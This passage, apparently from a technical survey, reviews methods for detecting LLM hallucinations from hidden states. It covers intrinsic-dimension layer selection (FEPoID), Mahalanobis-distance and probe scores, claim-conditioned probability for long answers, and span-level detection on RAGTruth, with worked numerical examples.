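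Intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways the hidden states vary, also peaked in the same band. The peak shrank sharply on shuffled text and was absent in untrained models, so it seems to come from processing language.

These results could explain why error detection improves up to the middle layers, but not why it gets worse afterwards, because accuracy on the meaning tasks mostly stayed level through the remaining layers.

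The signal may decline because later layers turn towards predicting the next word. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, tested this by changing hidden states while three models did calendar arithmetic, such as working out which month is four months after March. Changing the state at "March" to resemble another month affected the answer mainly in the first two-thirds of the layers, while changing the state at the prompt's last token, from which the model predicts the answer, affected it mainly in the last third. The pattern also held for weekdays and clock times.

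*Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* (Antonello and Cheng, 2024) found a similar division using brain scans. Layers with higher intrinsic dimension predicted brain activity better (a correlation of 0.85), and the models moved towards next-token prediction after the peak.

None of these studies measured hallucinations. A late layer could mainly serve to predict the next word and still contain plenty of information about an earlier mistake.

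### The distance between right and wrong answers

Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, looked at errors directly. The study used Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B after quantization, which stores a model's weights with less precision, here four bits each, to save memory. At every layer, Aiersilan trained probes on the last token of each answer and also computed a separation ratio:

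$$\text{separation ratio} = \frac{\text{distance between the centroids of right and wrong answers}}{\text{spread within each group}}.$$

If the centroids are 3 units apart and the spread is 6, the ratio is 0.5. Doubling every vector leaves the ratio unchanged, so a layer doesn't score higher just because its vectors are longer.

On the three natural-language datasets, probes peaked at layers 13 to 18 of 32 for Llama and Mistral and at layers 19 to 25 of 28 for Qwen. Their best AUROCs ranged from 0.904 to 0.998. The separation ratio rose through the early layers and levelled off at about the depth where the probes peaked. The probes' improvement therefore reflects a change in how far apart the two groups lie, not just an artifact of the classifier.

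The Qwen result fits poorly with the idea that detection declines once the model turns to prediction. In Haim and McNamee's tests, which included Qwen2.5-7B, the prediction phase took up roughly the last third of the layers. That phase would start at about layer 19, where the probes were only beginning to reach their best scores.

The exact peak layers are uncertain because each dataset had only 80 test items, a fifth of its 400. At that size, with balanced classes, an AUROC of 0.91 has a standard error of about 0.03. The study also has no full-precision baseline, so it doesn't show whether quantization moves the peak.

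A bigger limitation is that the benchmarks supplied the right and wrong answers, so the models didn't make these mistakes themselves. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) used answers supplied by TruthfulQA to compute the direction from the centroid of right answers to the centroid of wrong ones. When they used this direction to detect errors in Qwen's own answers, the AUROC was 0.477, slightly below chance.

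The separation ratio also differs from a density score. It requires labels, and it treats spread in every direction alike, whereas MD divides by the variance in each direction. Two layers with the same ratio could therefore give very different MD results.

### Surface detail and word identity

Late layers may also restore details of wording that middle layers had dropped. Cheng and colleagues trained classifiers to detect whether a particular word had appeared in the input. Accuracy fell sharply in the early layers and tended to recover after the intrinsic-dimension peak, probably because the model again needs information about specific words to produce its output.

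Wang and colleagues suggest that the return of surface detail makes late layers less useful for detecting hallucinations. To support this, they trained linear probes at the layer FEPoID chose and at the three layers on either side. The chosen layer was usually best or nearly best, but some differences were tiny. On a news-topic task, all seven layers scored between 0.983 and 0.984. The test left out the late layers where surface detail is supposed to return, so it can't show that this detail makes detection worse.

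A more specific hypothesis for MD is that, in late layers, differences between words account for so much of the variance that they hide the differences between right and wrong answers. This would happen if errors shift hidden states along the same directions that distinguish words, because MD divides the squared shift in each direction by the variance in that direction. Larger variance in other directions wouldn't have this effect. For example, an error that shifts the hidden state by 3 units in a direction with variance 1 adds 9 to the MD. If differences between words raise that variance to 9, the same shift adds only 1. Rare words could also lie far from the reference mean, giving a correct but unusual name a high score.

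No published study appears to test this hypothesis. Haim and McNamee found that in late layers the angles between hidden states reflect how similar the next-word predictions are, while the vectors' lengths vary with the token and its context. This makes the hypothesis plausible, but they didn't compute MD or label any errors.

Per-token MD worked best at the last layer in only two cases, Gemma's MMLU and SamSum answers, and these offer mixed evidence. MMLU answers come from a few fixed options, so differences between words should matter less. But SamSum summaries use a much wider range of words, and on Llama's MMLU answers, per-token MD still worked best at the middle layers.

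### Estimating intrinsic dimension

The intrinsic dimension of a set of points is the number of variables needed to describe it locally. A curved wire sits in three-dimensional space, but its intrinsic dimension is 1 because a single number, the distance along the wire, gives any position on it. Cheng and colleagues found intrinsic dimensions in the tens for hidden states with 4,096 entries.

The TwoNN method estimates a dataset's intrinsic dimension from each point's two nearest neighbours. Facco, d'Errico and colleagues introduced it in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (2017). They used only two neighbours because uneven density and curvature affect the estimate less at short range.

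Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the distances from a point to its first and second neighbours, and let $\mu = r_2/r_1$. If the points nearby are evenly spread in $d$ dimensions, the first neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius $r_2$. The volume of a ball grows as the radius to the power $d$, so the chance that the first neighbour lies within $r_2/x$ is $x^{-d}$. This gives

$$P(\mu > x) = x^{-d}, \qquad -\log P(\mu > x) = d\,\log x .$$

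The user computes $\mu$ for every point, plots the second relationship and fits a straight line through the origin. The slope is the estimate of $d$. The median of $\mu$ is $2^{1/d}$, so the second neighbour is typically twice as far away as the first in one dimension, 7% farther in ten dimensions and 3.5% farther in twenty.

None of this requires knowing which answers are correct. Noise can dominate at very short distances, so Cheng and colleagues used an extension of TwoNN that also uses larger neighbourhoods.

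### The FEPoID rule

FEPoID stands for First Effective Peak of Intrinsic Dimension. Wang and colleagues noticed that intrinsic dimension often peaks twice, once in the middle layers and again, often higher, near the end. They interpret the earlier peak as abstract meaning and the later one as surface detail. The rule therefore takes the first peak, with a check to avoid small bumps on the way up:

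1. Take one hidden state per answer and estimate the intrinsic dimension $d_\ell$ at each layer $\ell$.
2. Find every layer whose value is higher than its neighbours'.
3. Starting from the earliest peak, look ahead $w$ layers. Discard the peak if the values rise without a break from $d_{\ell+1}$ to $d_{\ell+w}$ and end above $d_\ell$.
4. Choose the earliest peak that remains, or the earliest of all if none does.

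Suppose a 12-layer model has these values and $w = 3$.

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic dimension | 8 | 11 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 17 | 15 | 13 | 14 | 19 | 21 | 18 |

The peaks are at layers 2, 6 and 11. The rule discards layer 2 because the next three values rise from 10 to 14. It selects layer 6 because the values after it fall. Taking the highest value would give layer 11.

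A longer window can make the check weaker, since the rise has to continue for longer without a break. With $w = 7$, the rule would keep the small bump at layer 2 because the values dip at layer 7. Wang and colleagues used $w = 7$ for most models and $w = 3$ for the smallest. They report that $w$ barely affected performance, except that larger values worked better on TriviaQA when they read the end of the first sentence.

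The two-peak pattern isn't universal. In Cheng and colleagues' models, the later peak was usually the smaller one. They used a different estimator, and ordinary text passages instead of generated answers. Either could explain the difference.

Another proposal is to choose layers at a relative minimum of intrinsic dimension instead of a peak. *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues, 2023) bases this proposal on models of images and proteins. Cheng and colleagues point out that this work averaged the token vectors, while theirs used the last token. So the best rule may depend on which tokens the detector scores.

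### How much the rule gains

Wang and colleagues compared rules for choosing a layer by training a probe at the layer each rule chose. One rule, validation loss, trains a probe at every layer and picks the layer whose probe has the lowest loss on held-out labelled answers. Another, curvature, needs no labels and picks the layer where the path of hidden states from token to token turns least sharply. The table gives AUROC at the last generated token, averaged over five question-answering datasets or two summarisation datasets.

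| Model and task | FEPoID | Validation loss | Curvature | Highest intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B Instruct, questions | 0.725 | 0.725 | 0.697 | 0.684 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, questions | 0.853 | 0.846 | 0.847 | 0.807 |
| Llama 8B base, questions | 0.790 | 0.785 | 0.770 | 0.737 |
| Llama 3B, questions | 0.754 | 0.754 | 0.720 | 0.724 |
| Llama 1B, questions | 0.706 | 0.711 | 0.702 | 0.648 |
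| Llama 8B Instruct, summaries | 0.608 | 0.591 | 0.571 | 0.600 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, summaries | 0.771 | 0.712 | 0.741 | 0.734 |

On question answering with Llama-Instruct, FEPoID scores 0.7253 and validation loss 0.7250, a difference far too small to matter. On Mistral, FEPoID scores 0.8531 and curvature 0.8472. On the 1-billion-parameter Llama, validation loss is slightly better than FEPoID. The clearest gain is on Mistral's summaries, where FEPoID leads the next best rule by 0.03. Taking the first peak instead of the highest also helps in every comparison, though by less than 0.01 on Llama's summaries.

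Matching validation loss without labels helps little here, because training the probe already requires thousands of labelled answers. The difference in computing time is also small, since FEPoID took about 10 seconds for all 32 layers and validation loss took about 30.

The comparison leaves out the simplest label-free rule, taking the middle layer. Lee and colleagues tested it on three models and three datasets with supplied answers. The middle layer averaged 0.941, compared with 0.952 for the best layer and 0.918 for the last. If results on the models' own answers were similar, FEPoID could improve only slightly on the middle layer.

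Lee and colleagues also tried ranking layers by Cohen's $d$, which, much like Aiersilan's ratio, measures the gap between right and wrong answers in standard deviations. Averaging probes from the five top-ranked layers gave 0.943, compared with 0.954 when they ranked layers by the probes' cross-validated performance. So probes don't always work best at the layers where right and wrong answers lie farthest apart.

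### Local intrinsic dimension as a truthfulness score

Intrinsic dimension can also score individual answers. Yin, Srinivasa and Chang (2024), in *Characterizing Truthfulness in Large Language Model Generations with Local Intrinsic Dimension*, estimate it around the last token's hidden state, using the distances $r_1,\dots,r_k$ to that state's $k$ nearest neighbours among other answers:

$$m = \frac{k-1}{\sum_{i<k}\,(\log r_k - \log r_i)}.$$

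Neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4 give a score of about 1, while neighbours at 3.6, 3.8 and 4 give about 13. A high score counts as a sign of error, on the theory that a false answer mixes the patterns of human text with those of the model's own output. Like MD, the score is high for an isolated answer, because such an answer is about equally far from all its neighbours.

With 500 neighbours, a version that corrects for uneven density averaged 0.746 AUROC on Llama-2-7B and 0.764 on Llama-2-13B. The best competing method, semantic entropy, averaged 0.694 and 0.736. Yin and colleagues also found that detection performance rose and fell across the layers with average intrinsic dimension, but one or two layers later. They therefore used the layer just after the one with the highest average intrinsic dimension.

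When Wang and colleagues tested the same approach, it averaged 0.530 on Llama-Instruct and 0.558 on Mistral-Instruct, barely better than guessing. The layer rule is probably part of the reason. If the later peak is the higher one, the rule selects a layer near the end, and they found a large gap between the chosen layer and the best one. The two studies also used different models and ways of grading answers, so it is hard to say how much the layer rule contributed. Cutting answers after the first sentence helped only slightly, so run-on text isn't the main cause.

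### Testing the rule on Mahalanobis distance

A rule developed for probes may well not carry over to per-token MD. Stretching all the hidden states in one direction leaves every MD unchanged, but it can change which points are nearest neighbours, and therefore the TwoNN estimate. The intrinsic-dimension peak could then move to another layer without changing the MD scores.

Per-token scoring also mixes different kinds of words. *The Changing Geometry of Grammar* (Vallisa, Ravenda and colleagues, 2026) found that intrinsic dimension rises and falls at earlier layers for function words, such as "the" and "of", than for content words, such as nouns and verbs. A curve computed from only the final token of each answer may therefore peak at a different layer than a curve computed from all tokens.

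A direct test could reuse the models and datasets from Vazhentsev and colleagues' study:

1. Record the hidden states of every generated token and grade the answers. Split the answers into a reference set, a selection set and a test set.
2. Compute the average per-token MD at every layer, using the same filtered reference answers throughout.
3. Apply FEPoID to the selection set without its grades, using the last token of each answer and then one randomly chosen token. Repeat this for function words and content words separately.
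4. Choose a layer by each alternative rule: the middle layer, the last layer, the highest intrinsic dimension and the best prediction rejection ratio on the graded selection set.
5. Compare the chosen layers' prediction rejection ratios on the test set, resampling whole answers to estimate the error.

With one token per answer, neighbouring tokens from the same sentence can't dominate the TwoNN estimate. FEPoID would be worth using if the layer it picks reliably beat the middle layer and did nearly as well as the layer chosen using graded answers. Gemma's MMLU answers would be a hard test, because the last layer works best there and FEPoID favours early peaks.

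The same data could test the word-identity hypothesis. For words that occur often enough, the user would subtract each word's average hidden state before computing MD, then repeat the test, subtracting the next word's average instead. If differences between words harm the late layers, subtracting these averages should improve the late layers' scores much more than the middle layers'.

Both tests need many more reference tokens than dimensions. With too few, a difference between layers could just reflect errors in the covariance estimates. When Lee and colleagues rescaled hidden states to have equal variance in every direction, as MD implicitly does, their probe's AUROC fell from 0.952 to 0.790, which they attribute to amplified noise in low-variance directions.

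## Can density scores single out a false claim in a long answer?

Density scores alone are weak at singling out a false claim in a long answer. In the main test, a supervised Mahalanobis score ranked a random false claim above a random true one 65% of the time, compared with 72% for a method based on word probabilities. Combining the two reached 75%, so the Mahalanobis score adds some useful information. However, the test pooled claims from many answers, so these figures may overstate how well the scores find the false claim within a single answer.

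### From a long answer to labelled claims

*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes the whole response as often too coarse a unit for judging correctness and the single token as too fine to have a meaning. The usual procedure for scoring claims comes from Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*:

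1. Ask the model for a biography of a famous person, with a limit of 256 tokens, and delete the last sentence if it is unfinished.
2. Have GPT-4 split the biography into claims.
3. Match the words of each claim to the words of the biography, which gives the claim a set of token positions.
4. Score the tokens at those positions and combine the scores into one.
5. Label the claim with FactScore, a tool that looks up Wikipedia passages and asks ChatGPT whether they support it.

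The claims were about 100 people whom GPT-4 had listed as the most famous since 1900. Depending on the model, 6% to 29% of the claims were false.

Steps 3 and 5 both introduce errors. Fadeeva and colleagues couldn't match about 5% of Vicuna 13B's claims to the biography, often because the splitter had used words that weren't in it, so they dropped those claims. FactScore's labels agreed with human annotators on only 77% of a sample of 100 claims. All five detectors they tested had an AUROC 0.01 to 0.04 higher with the human labels, so the automatic labels probably make detectors look slightly worse than they are.

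To show readers the result, the system highlights the tokens of every claim whose score passes a threshold, except tokens that also belong to a claim it classifies as reliable. In the biography of Ruth Ellery, the true and false claims about her birth share some words, which would stay unmarked if the detector scored both claims correctly.

### Claim-conditioned probability

The strongest single score in the main test was claim-conditioned probability (CCP), which Fadeeva and colleagues introduced along with the procedure. A word can have a low probability for reasons unrelated to truth, because the model could mention several different facts next or phrase the same fact in several ways. CCP is meant to remove both kinds of uncertainty and keep only the uncertainty about the fact itself.

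For each word, the method takes the ten most probable alternatives at that position and substitutes them one at a time. A natural language inference (NLI) model, which classifies whether one text entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another, then compares each new version with the original. The score is

$$\mathrm{CCP}(x_j)=\frac{\sum_{k\,\in\,\text{entail}} P(x_j^k)}{\sum_{k\,\in\,\text{entail or contradict}} P(x_j^k)},$$

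where $P(x_j^k)$ is the probability the model gave to the $k$-th alternative at position $j$, and the original word counts as entailing itself.

Suppose the model writes "Her first novel appeared in autumn", and its probabilities for the last word are 0.4 for "autumn", 0.3 for "fall", 0.1 for "spring" and 0.2 for "London". "Fall" means the same as "autumn", so CCP adds their probabilities to get 0.7. It then divides this by 0.8, the total after including "spring", which contradicts the original. CCP excludes "London" because that word would have started a different claim. The result is about 0.88, although the probability of "autumn" alone was only 0.4.

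The claim's uncertainty is one minus the product of its words' CCPs, with function words such as "the" always counting as 1. Because the CCPs are multiplied, one doubtful word can sharply raise the claim's uncertainty. If one ten-word claim has nine words at 0.99 and one at 0.3, and another has all ten at 0.92, both average about 0.92. Their products are about 0.27 and 0.43, so the first claim ranks as more suspicious. Fadeeva and colleagues found that the product worked slightly better than the average or the minimum.

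CCP is still a strong baseline. In *Kernel Token Contradiction*, Dentan, Canesse and colleagues (2026) compared it with other methods that use the model's token probabilities, on 9,359 claims from 16 models in four languages. CCP had the best overall AUROC, and multiplying token scores was again the best way to combine them. Their own method replaces the NLI model with counts of neighbouring words in Wikipedia. It is much faster and was more precise on the most suspicious claims, with an average precision of 0.78 against 0.69 in the range where a detector catches up to a fifth of the false claims. They did not include a density score in the comparison.

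### The test on Mistral 7B

Vazhentsev and colleagues applied SATRMD, their regression over each layer's average relative distance, to claims from Mistral 7B. The table also gives the area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC), where precision is the share of flagged claims that are false and recall is the share of false claims that are flagged. A random score has a PR-AUC equal to the proportion of false claims, so the baseline depends on the dataset.

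| Score | AUROC | PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA probe | 0.489 | 0.166 |
| Claim probability | 0.620 | 0.271 |
| P(True) | 0.638 | 0.276 |
| SATRMD | 0.647 | 0.275 |
| CCP | 0.716 | 0.388 |
| SATRMD+CCP | 0.739 | 0.414 |
| HUQ-SATRMD | 0.750 | 0.410 |

Claim probability is the product of the probabilities of the claim's tokens, and P(True) is obtained by asking the model whether the claim is true. SATRMD barely beats either method, and unlike them it needs labelled claims for training. CCP clearly beats all three without needing labelled claims.

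The last two rows combine the distances with CCP, one through the regression and the other, apparently, through the hybrid ranking rule with CCP in place of sequence probability. A rough calculation shows how much new information the distances supply. If the scores of true and false claims followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.647 would mean that false claims score 0.53 standard deviations higher on average. CCP's 0.716 corresponds to 0.81. If the two scores had unrelated errors, the best weighted sum would separate the groups by

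$$\sqrt{0.53^2+0.81^2}\approx 0.97$$

standard deviations, for an AUROC of about 0.75. The better combination reached exactly that. The distances therefore seem to pick up something that CCP misses almost entirely, but the signal is small.

Vazhentsev and colleagues don't report how many claims they tested. In *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*, a similar study of a later Mistral 7B, Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) extracted about 24 claims per text. At that rate, 100 biographies would yield roughly 2,400 claims. If a sixth of those were false, each AUROC would have a standard error of about 0.015. The actual error would be larger because claims from one biography are not independent, so SATRMD's lead of 0.027 over claim probability could easily be chance. The gain of 0.034 from adding distances to CCP is less likely to be chance, since the combined score includes CCP and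 should share most of its sampling error.

They also don't report how they chose the reference tokens for this task. Their filter for other datasets keeps or discards whole responses, which would be hard to apply strictly here. With 24 claims per biography and a sixth of them false, only about 1% of biographies would be free of errors if the errors fell at random. A natural alternative is to keep only the tokens of true claims, which would include "Ruth Ellery was born" and exclude "1931". Anyone repeating the test would have to choose a method, and the choice could change the result, since filtering made a large difference for whole responses.

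The probe's score of 0.489 probably understates how well such probes work. Shelmanov and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on biographies from Mistral 7B and averaged its output over each claim's tokens. It had a PR-AUC of 0.54 on new biographies, compared with 0.50 for CCP and 0.29 for random guessing. It also beat CCP on five of seven other subjects, including books, landmarks and cities, without training on them. When Stacey and colleagues re-tested the same probe on whole responses, it did far better than Vazhentsev and colleagues had found. Together, these results suggest that the probe that scored 0.489 was badly trained, which makes its score poor evidence that distances beat probes on claims.

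### How averaging dilutes an error

SATRMD's result may be weak partly because it averages over all of a claim's tokens. Mistral 7B's hidden states have 4,096 dimensions. Under the earlier assumption of independent Gaussian tokens, the Mahalanobis distance (MD) of one token therefore has a standard deviation of about 91, and the average over $N$ tokens has a standard deviation of about $91/\sqrt{N}$.

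Suppose an error adds 300 to the MD of one token and doesn't change the others. With a standard deviation of 91, that token is 300/91 = 3.3 standard deviations above normal. Averaging over a five-token claim reduces the rise to 60 and the standard deviation to about 40, so the claim is only 1.5 standard deviations above normal. Over a hundred-token response, the rise is 3 and the standard deviation is 9, a separation of 0.33 standard deviations. Averaging over $N$ tokens divides the separation by $\sqrt{N}$.

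Averaging helps, however, if the error shifts every token. A rise of 60 at each token is hard to detect from a single token, but the average also rises by 60 while its standard deviation falls, so the separation in standard deviations grows by a factor of $\sqrt{N}$. The table gives both cases in standard deviations.

| Tokens averaged | One token rises by 300 | Every token rises by 60 |
|---|---|---|
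| 1 | 3.3 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 0.33 | 6.6 |

A biography that is correct except for a wrong birth year should resemble the middle column. A biography of someone the model has no information about, with every detail made up, fits the right-hand column. Scoring each claim separately helps in the first case but hurts in the second, where it leaves out most of the tokens that share the shift.

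Token scores in real responses are not independent, which weakens both effects. If the scores of any two tokens in a response had a correlation of 0.3, the five-token average would have a standard deviation of 60 instead of 40, and both kinds of error would stand out by 1.0 standard deviation. Over a hundred tokens, the single error would stand out by only 0.06 standard deviations, and the shared shift by 1.2 instead of the 6.6 expected with independent scores.

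A separation of 1.5 standard deviations corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.85, well above SATRMD's 0.647. An error in a five-token claim with independent tokens would need to add only about 110 to one token's MD to match SATRMD's separation of 0.53 standard deviations. That is barely more than the normal variation of a single token. SATRMD uses relative distances from many layers, so this is only an analogy, but it suggests that dilution isn't the only problem. The errors themselves may barely shift the hidden states in ways that MD detects.

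The method of combining token scores could still be improved. Under the same assumptions, taking the highest score among five tokens would keep the separation at about 3.2 standard deviations, but the maximum was not the best choice for probability-based scores in Dentan and colleagues' tests. The product, which works well for CCP, has no simple equivalent for distances. Multiplying probabilities amounts to adding their logarithms, but adding distances would give a six-token claim a score about 4,096 higher than a five-token claim, regardless of their content.

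### A bad claim or a bad biography

An AUROC computed over claims pooled from different answers can be high even if the detector can't tell claims in the same answer apart. Suppose two biographies have ten claims each, with five false in the first and one false in the second. A detector gives every claim in the first biography a score of 2 and every claim in the second a score of 1. The 6 false and 14 true claims form 84 pairs of one false and one true claim. The false claim scores higher in 45 pairs, the scores tie in 34, and the true claim scores higher in 5. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is 62/84, or 0.74.

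This detector would warn that the first biography is unreliable, but it would not show which five claims to check. Mahalanobis scores could easily behave this way. Every claim about an obscure person might lie far from the reference set, and models also make more mistakes about obscure people. Vazhentsev and colleagues report only a pooled figure, so we can't tell how much of SATRMD's 0.647 comes from ranking biographies rather than the claims within them.

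A better measure would compare false claims only with true claims from the same answer. In the example above, every such pair is a tie, so the AUROC would drop to 0.5. This measure would still work when claims overlap. If the two claims about Ellery's birth share five tokens and differ only in "Leeds" and "1931", the shared tokens add the same amount to both averages. An extra 300 at "1931" makes the averages differ by 50, and that difference normally has a standard deviation of about 21. The false claim would stand out by 2.3 standard deviations, the same as if the two differing tokens were compared directly.

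A claim's position in the answer may also matter. Fadeeva and colleagues found that every method they tested got worse as they included more sentences of a biography. They suggest that models begin with well-known facts and move on to less reliable ones.

### Reading each claim separately

Some later studies, such as *Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models* (2026), use density scores only as baselines for whole responses. In *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval*, Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026) tested SATRMD on claims, but they gave the model each claim by itself, as if it were the model's reply to the instruction "Generate true statement", and scored the hidden states from this new forward pass.

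Scoring each claim on its own avoids the problem of tokens that belong to several claims. It also removes the original context, so the hidden states no longer reflect how uncertain the model was when it wrote the answer. In some of the tests, another model had written the claim. The tests also had to exclude claims that don't make sense alone, such as "He rose to international fame", which removed 55% of one set of claims from Mistral's long answers.

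The supervised methods were trained only on claims built from PopQA, a set of short questions about people and things of varying popularity, and tested on nine datasets. The table gives AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B on PopQA, on two sets of claims taken from long answers, and averaged over all nine datasets. WildHallucinations covers subjects that Wikipedia does not.

| Method | PopQA | Mistral's long answers | WildHallucinations | Mean of nine |
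|---|---|---|---|---|
| SATRMD | 0.813 | 0.629 | 0.643 | 0.696 |
| Sequence probability | 0.782 | 0.699 | 0.700 | 0.716 |
| CCP | 0.725 | 0.691 | 0.691 | 0.698 |
| SAPLMA probe | 0.886 | 0.635 | 0.676 | 0.702 |
| UHead | 0.657 | 0.712 | 0.742 | 0.631 |
| INTRA | 0.893 | 0.664 | 0.735 | 0.777 |

SATRMD beat sequence probability on PopQA, the dataset it was trained for. On both sets of claims from long answers, it trailed sequence probability by about 0.06 to 0.07 and was the weakest method in the table. Its average was also lower than sequence probability's on the other two models, at 0.653 against 0.690 on Ministral 8B and 0.649 against 0.664 on Phi-4-mini. The training data probably explains part of SATRMD's weakness on long answers, because the probe's score fell just as sharply between PopQA and those claims. Even so, someone with labels for only one kind of claim would have done better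 to ignore them and use sequence probability.

UHead, from Shelmanov and colleagues, is a small network that uses the model's attention weights and token probabilities instead of its hidden states. It was the best of the trained detectors on both sets of long-answer claims. Unlike the others, it came already trained on claims from long answers, which gave it an advantage. But when Shelmanov and colleagues trained the same network on different inputs, hidden states alone gave a PR-AUC of 0.58 on biographies, against 0.64 for attention and probabilities. The versions that used hidden states began to overfit after one to three passes through the training data. Hidden states may not be the best source for finding false claims, whether a distance or a trained network scores them.

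Like SATRMD, INTRA, the new method from Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, computes a score at each layer and combines the scores by regression. It replaces the distance with a trained classifier, learns how much weight to give each token instead of averaging them equally, and uses only layers 11 to 22 of Llama's 32. The choice of layers accounts for little of its lead over SATRMD, since using all of them still gave a mean AUROC of 0.763. Most of the improvement must therefore come from the classifier, the token weights or both, and the comparison doesn't separate the two.

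Speed is the best argument for using distances instead of CCP. On Ministral 8B, SATRMD took about 31 milliseconds per claim and CCP about 563, because CCP has to run the NLI model on every alternative word. The difference matters less for long answers, which already take a while to generate. In Fadeeva and colleagues' test, CCP added 8% to the time needed to generate a biography, or 3% with a smaller NLI model that worked about as well. Sequence probability was about as fast as SATRMD, at 30 milliseconds, and requires no labelled claims or covariance matrices.

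## Can a token-level score mark where a hallucinated span begins and ends?

No published study appears to have tested a Mahalanobis or other reference-set density score on annotated hallucination spans, so the claim-level results are the most fine-grained direct evidence on whether density can locate an error. Studies of other signals suggest that a token-level score would find the start of a span much more easily than its end.

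*Correction with Backtracking Reduces Hallucination in Summarization* (2023) comes closest to a density test. It measures the cosine distance from each summary token to the nearest token of the source document, which is a nearest-neighbour score with a single document as its reference set. Over 5,000 samples, the average distance was clearly higher at the first word of a hallucinated span than at other words. But the vectors came from Flan-T5 XL, which isn't a decoder-only model, and an average doesn't show how often the distance would correctly identify that first word.

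### Why spans are harder than claims

In the claim tests, GPT-4 split the text into pieces and the detector only had to rank them. A span detector has to find the boundaries itself, and most tokens inside a false span are ordinary words. Suppose the biography of Ruth Ellery continues "In 1962 she moved to Edinburgh, where she taught chemistry", and everything from "Edinburgh" onwards is false. The words "where" and "she" in that span would fit equally well in a true sentence.

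*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is the main collection of human-marked spans. It has 17,790 responses from six models, which answered questions, summarised news or described businesses using supplied source text. Two annotators read each response and marked the text that contradicted the source or had no support in it. Unsupported text counts as hallucinated even if it is true.

The boundaries of a hallucinated span are often debatable. In one example, according to the source, 3D ultrasounds are recommended between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy, but the best pictures come between 24 and 30. The response gave the wider range for the best pictures, and annotators marked "between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures". Marking only the two numbers would also have been reasonable. Annotators agreed 91.8% of the time on whole responses and 78.8% on spans.

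Span detection is usually measured by precision and recall over marked text rather than flagged claims, and by their combined score, F1 = $2PR/(P+R)$. Niu and colleagues count characters, while *Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features* (2025) counts tokens so that long words don't weigh more. Long spans still weigh more than short ones under either count. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023) instead averages the coverage of each span, which gives every span equal weight and allows partial credit for imprecise boundaries.

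Marking hallucinated spans is much harder than flagging responses that contain them. GPT-4-turbo, prompted to find hallucinations in RAGTruth, had an F1 of 63% for classifying whole responses but only 28% for identifying the hallucinated characters. A Llama-2-13B model fine-tuned on the annotations reached 79% for responses and 53% for characters.

A detector can also get a respectable overlap score without finding any boundaries. *When Models Lie, We Learn* (Rykov, Petrushina et al., 2025) introduced PsiloQA and measured intersection over union, which is the amount of text marked by both detector and annotator divided by the amount marked by either. On English answers, token probability, CCP and a related score called Focus all got exactly 45.69%, although they ranked the characters differently. The most likely explanation is that the tuned thresholds flagged entire answers, so the overlap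 equalled the average share of an answer that was hallucinated. A fine-tuned text encoder reached 71%. The comparison did not include a density score.

### The first token and the tokens that follow

Snel and Oh (2025) proposed in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* that the first token of a hallucinated span carries a stronger signal than the later ones, which the model generates conditional on the error. For example, the model might spread its probability over many cities before writing "Edinburgh", but once it has written the name, it can easily predict ", where she".

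To test this, they recomputed the output probabilities for RAGTruth responses from Mistral 7B and three Llama 2 models. They grouped the hallucinated tokens by position within their span and compared each group with non-hallucinated tokens. The signals they compared included entropy, which measures how spread out the probability is over possible next tokens, and the probability of the generated token.

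| Position in span | AUROC |
|---|---|
| First token | close to 0.8 with entropy or perplexity, on all four models |
| Later tokens | slightly above 0.5 with every signal |

The later tokens may carry even less signal than this suggests. Snel and Oh reversed any signal whose AUROC averaged below 0.5 across positions, which tends to push weak results above chance. First-token detection also varied a lot between responses.

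Pooling all token positions hides how AUROC varies within a span. If a six-token span has an AUROC of 0.8 at its first token and 0.5 at each of the other five, the pooled figure is 0.55, so a detector that looks useless on average could still be fairly good at identifying where errors begin.

Even an AUROC of 0.8 is far too low for marking text, because span starts are rare. Rates reported in *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (Itkin, 2026) imply that a hallucinated span begins at roughly one word in 175 in RAGTruth. If scores for span starts and correct text followed normal distributions with equal standard deviations, flagging every word more than two standard deviations above the mean for correct text would catch about a fifth of the starts. About nine in ten alarms would fall on correct text.

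Snel and Oh did not test density or any other hidden-state signal, but they suggest that hidden states might strengthen the effect. A density score that picked up the same uncertainty would rise one token early, at "to", because the model predicts "Edinburgh" from the hidden state there. It would rise whether or not the model then chose the right city.

A similar pattern appears with classifiers trained on hidden states. In *External Observers May See More Clearly*, Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) trained a small neural network on the internal activations of SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The network's AUROC was 0.900 for the first token of a span and 0.716 for later tokens. Each figure measures how well the network separates one kind of token from all the others, not just from correct ones, so the figures aren't directly comparable with Snel and Oh's.

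The network was still poor at marking starts. Only 2.4% of the tokens began a span, and at its chosen cut-off, the network missed 61% of these starts, while about two-thirds of the tokens it flagged were not starts. On another model, TinyLlama, the F1 for later tokens in a span was 0.80, but flagging every token would have scored 0.73 because 57% of that test set consisted of such tokens.

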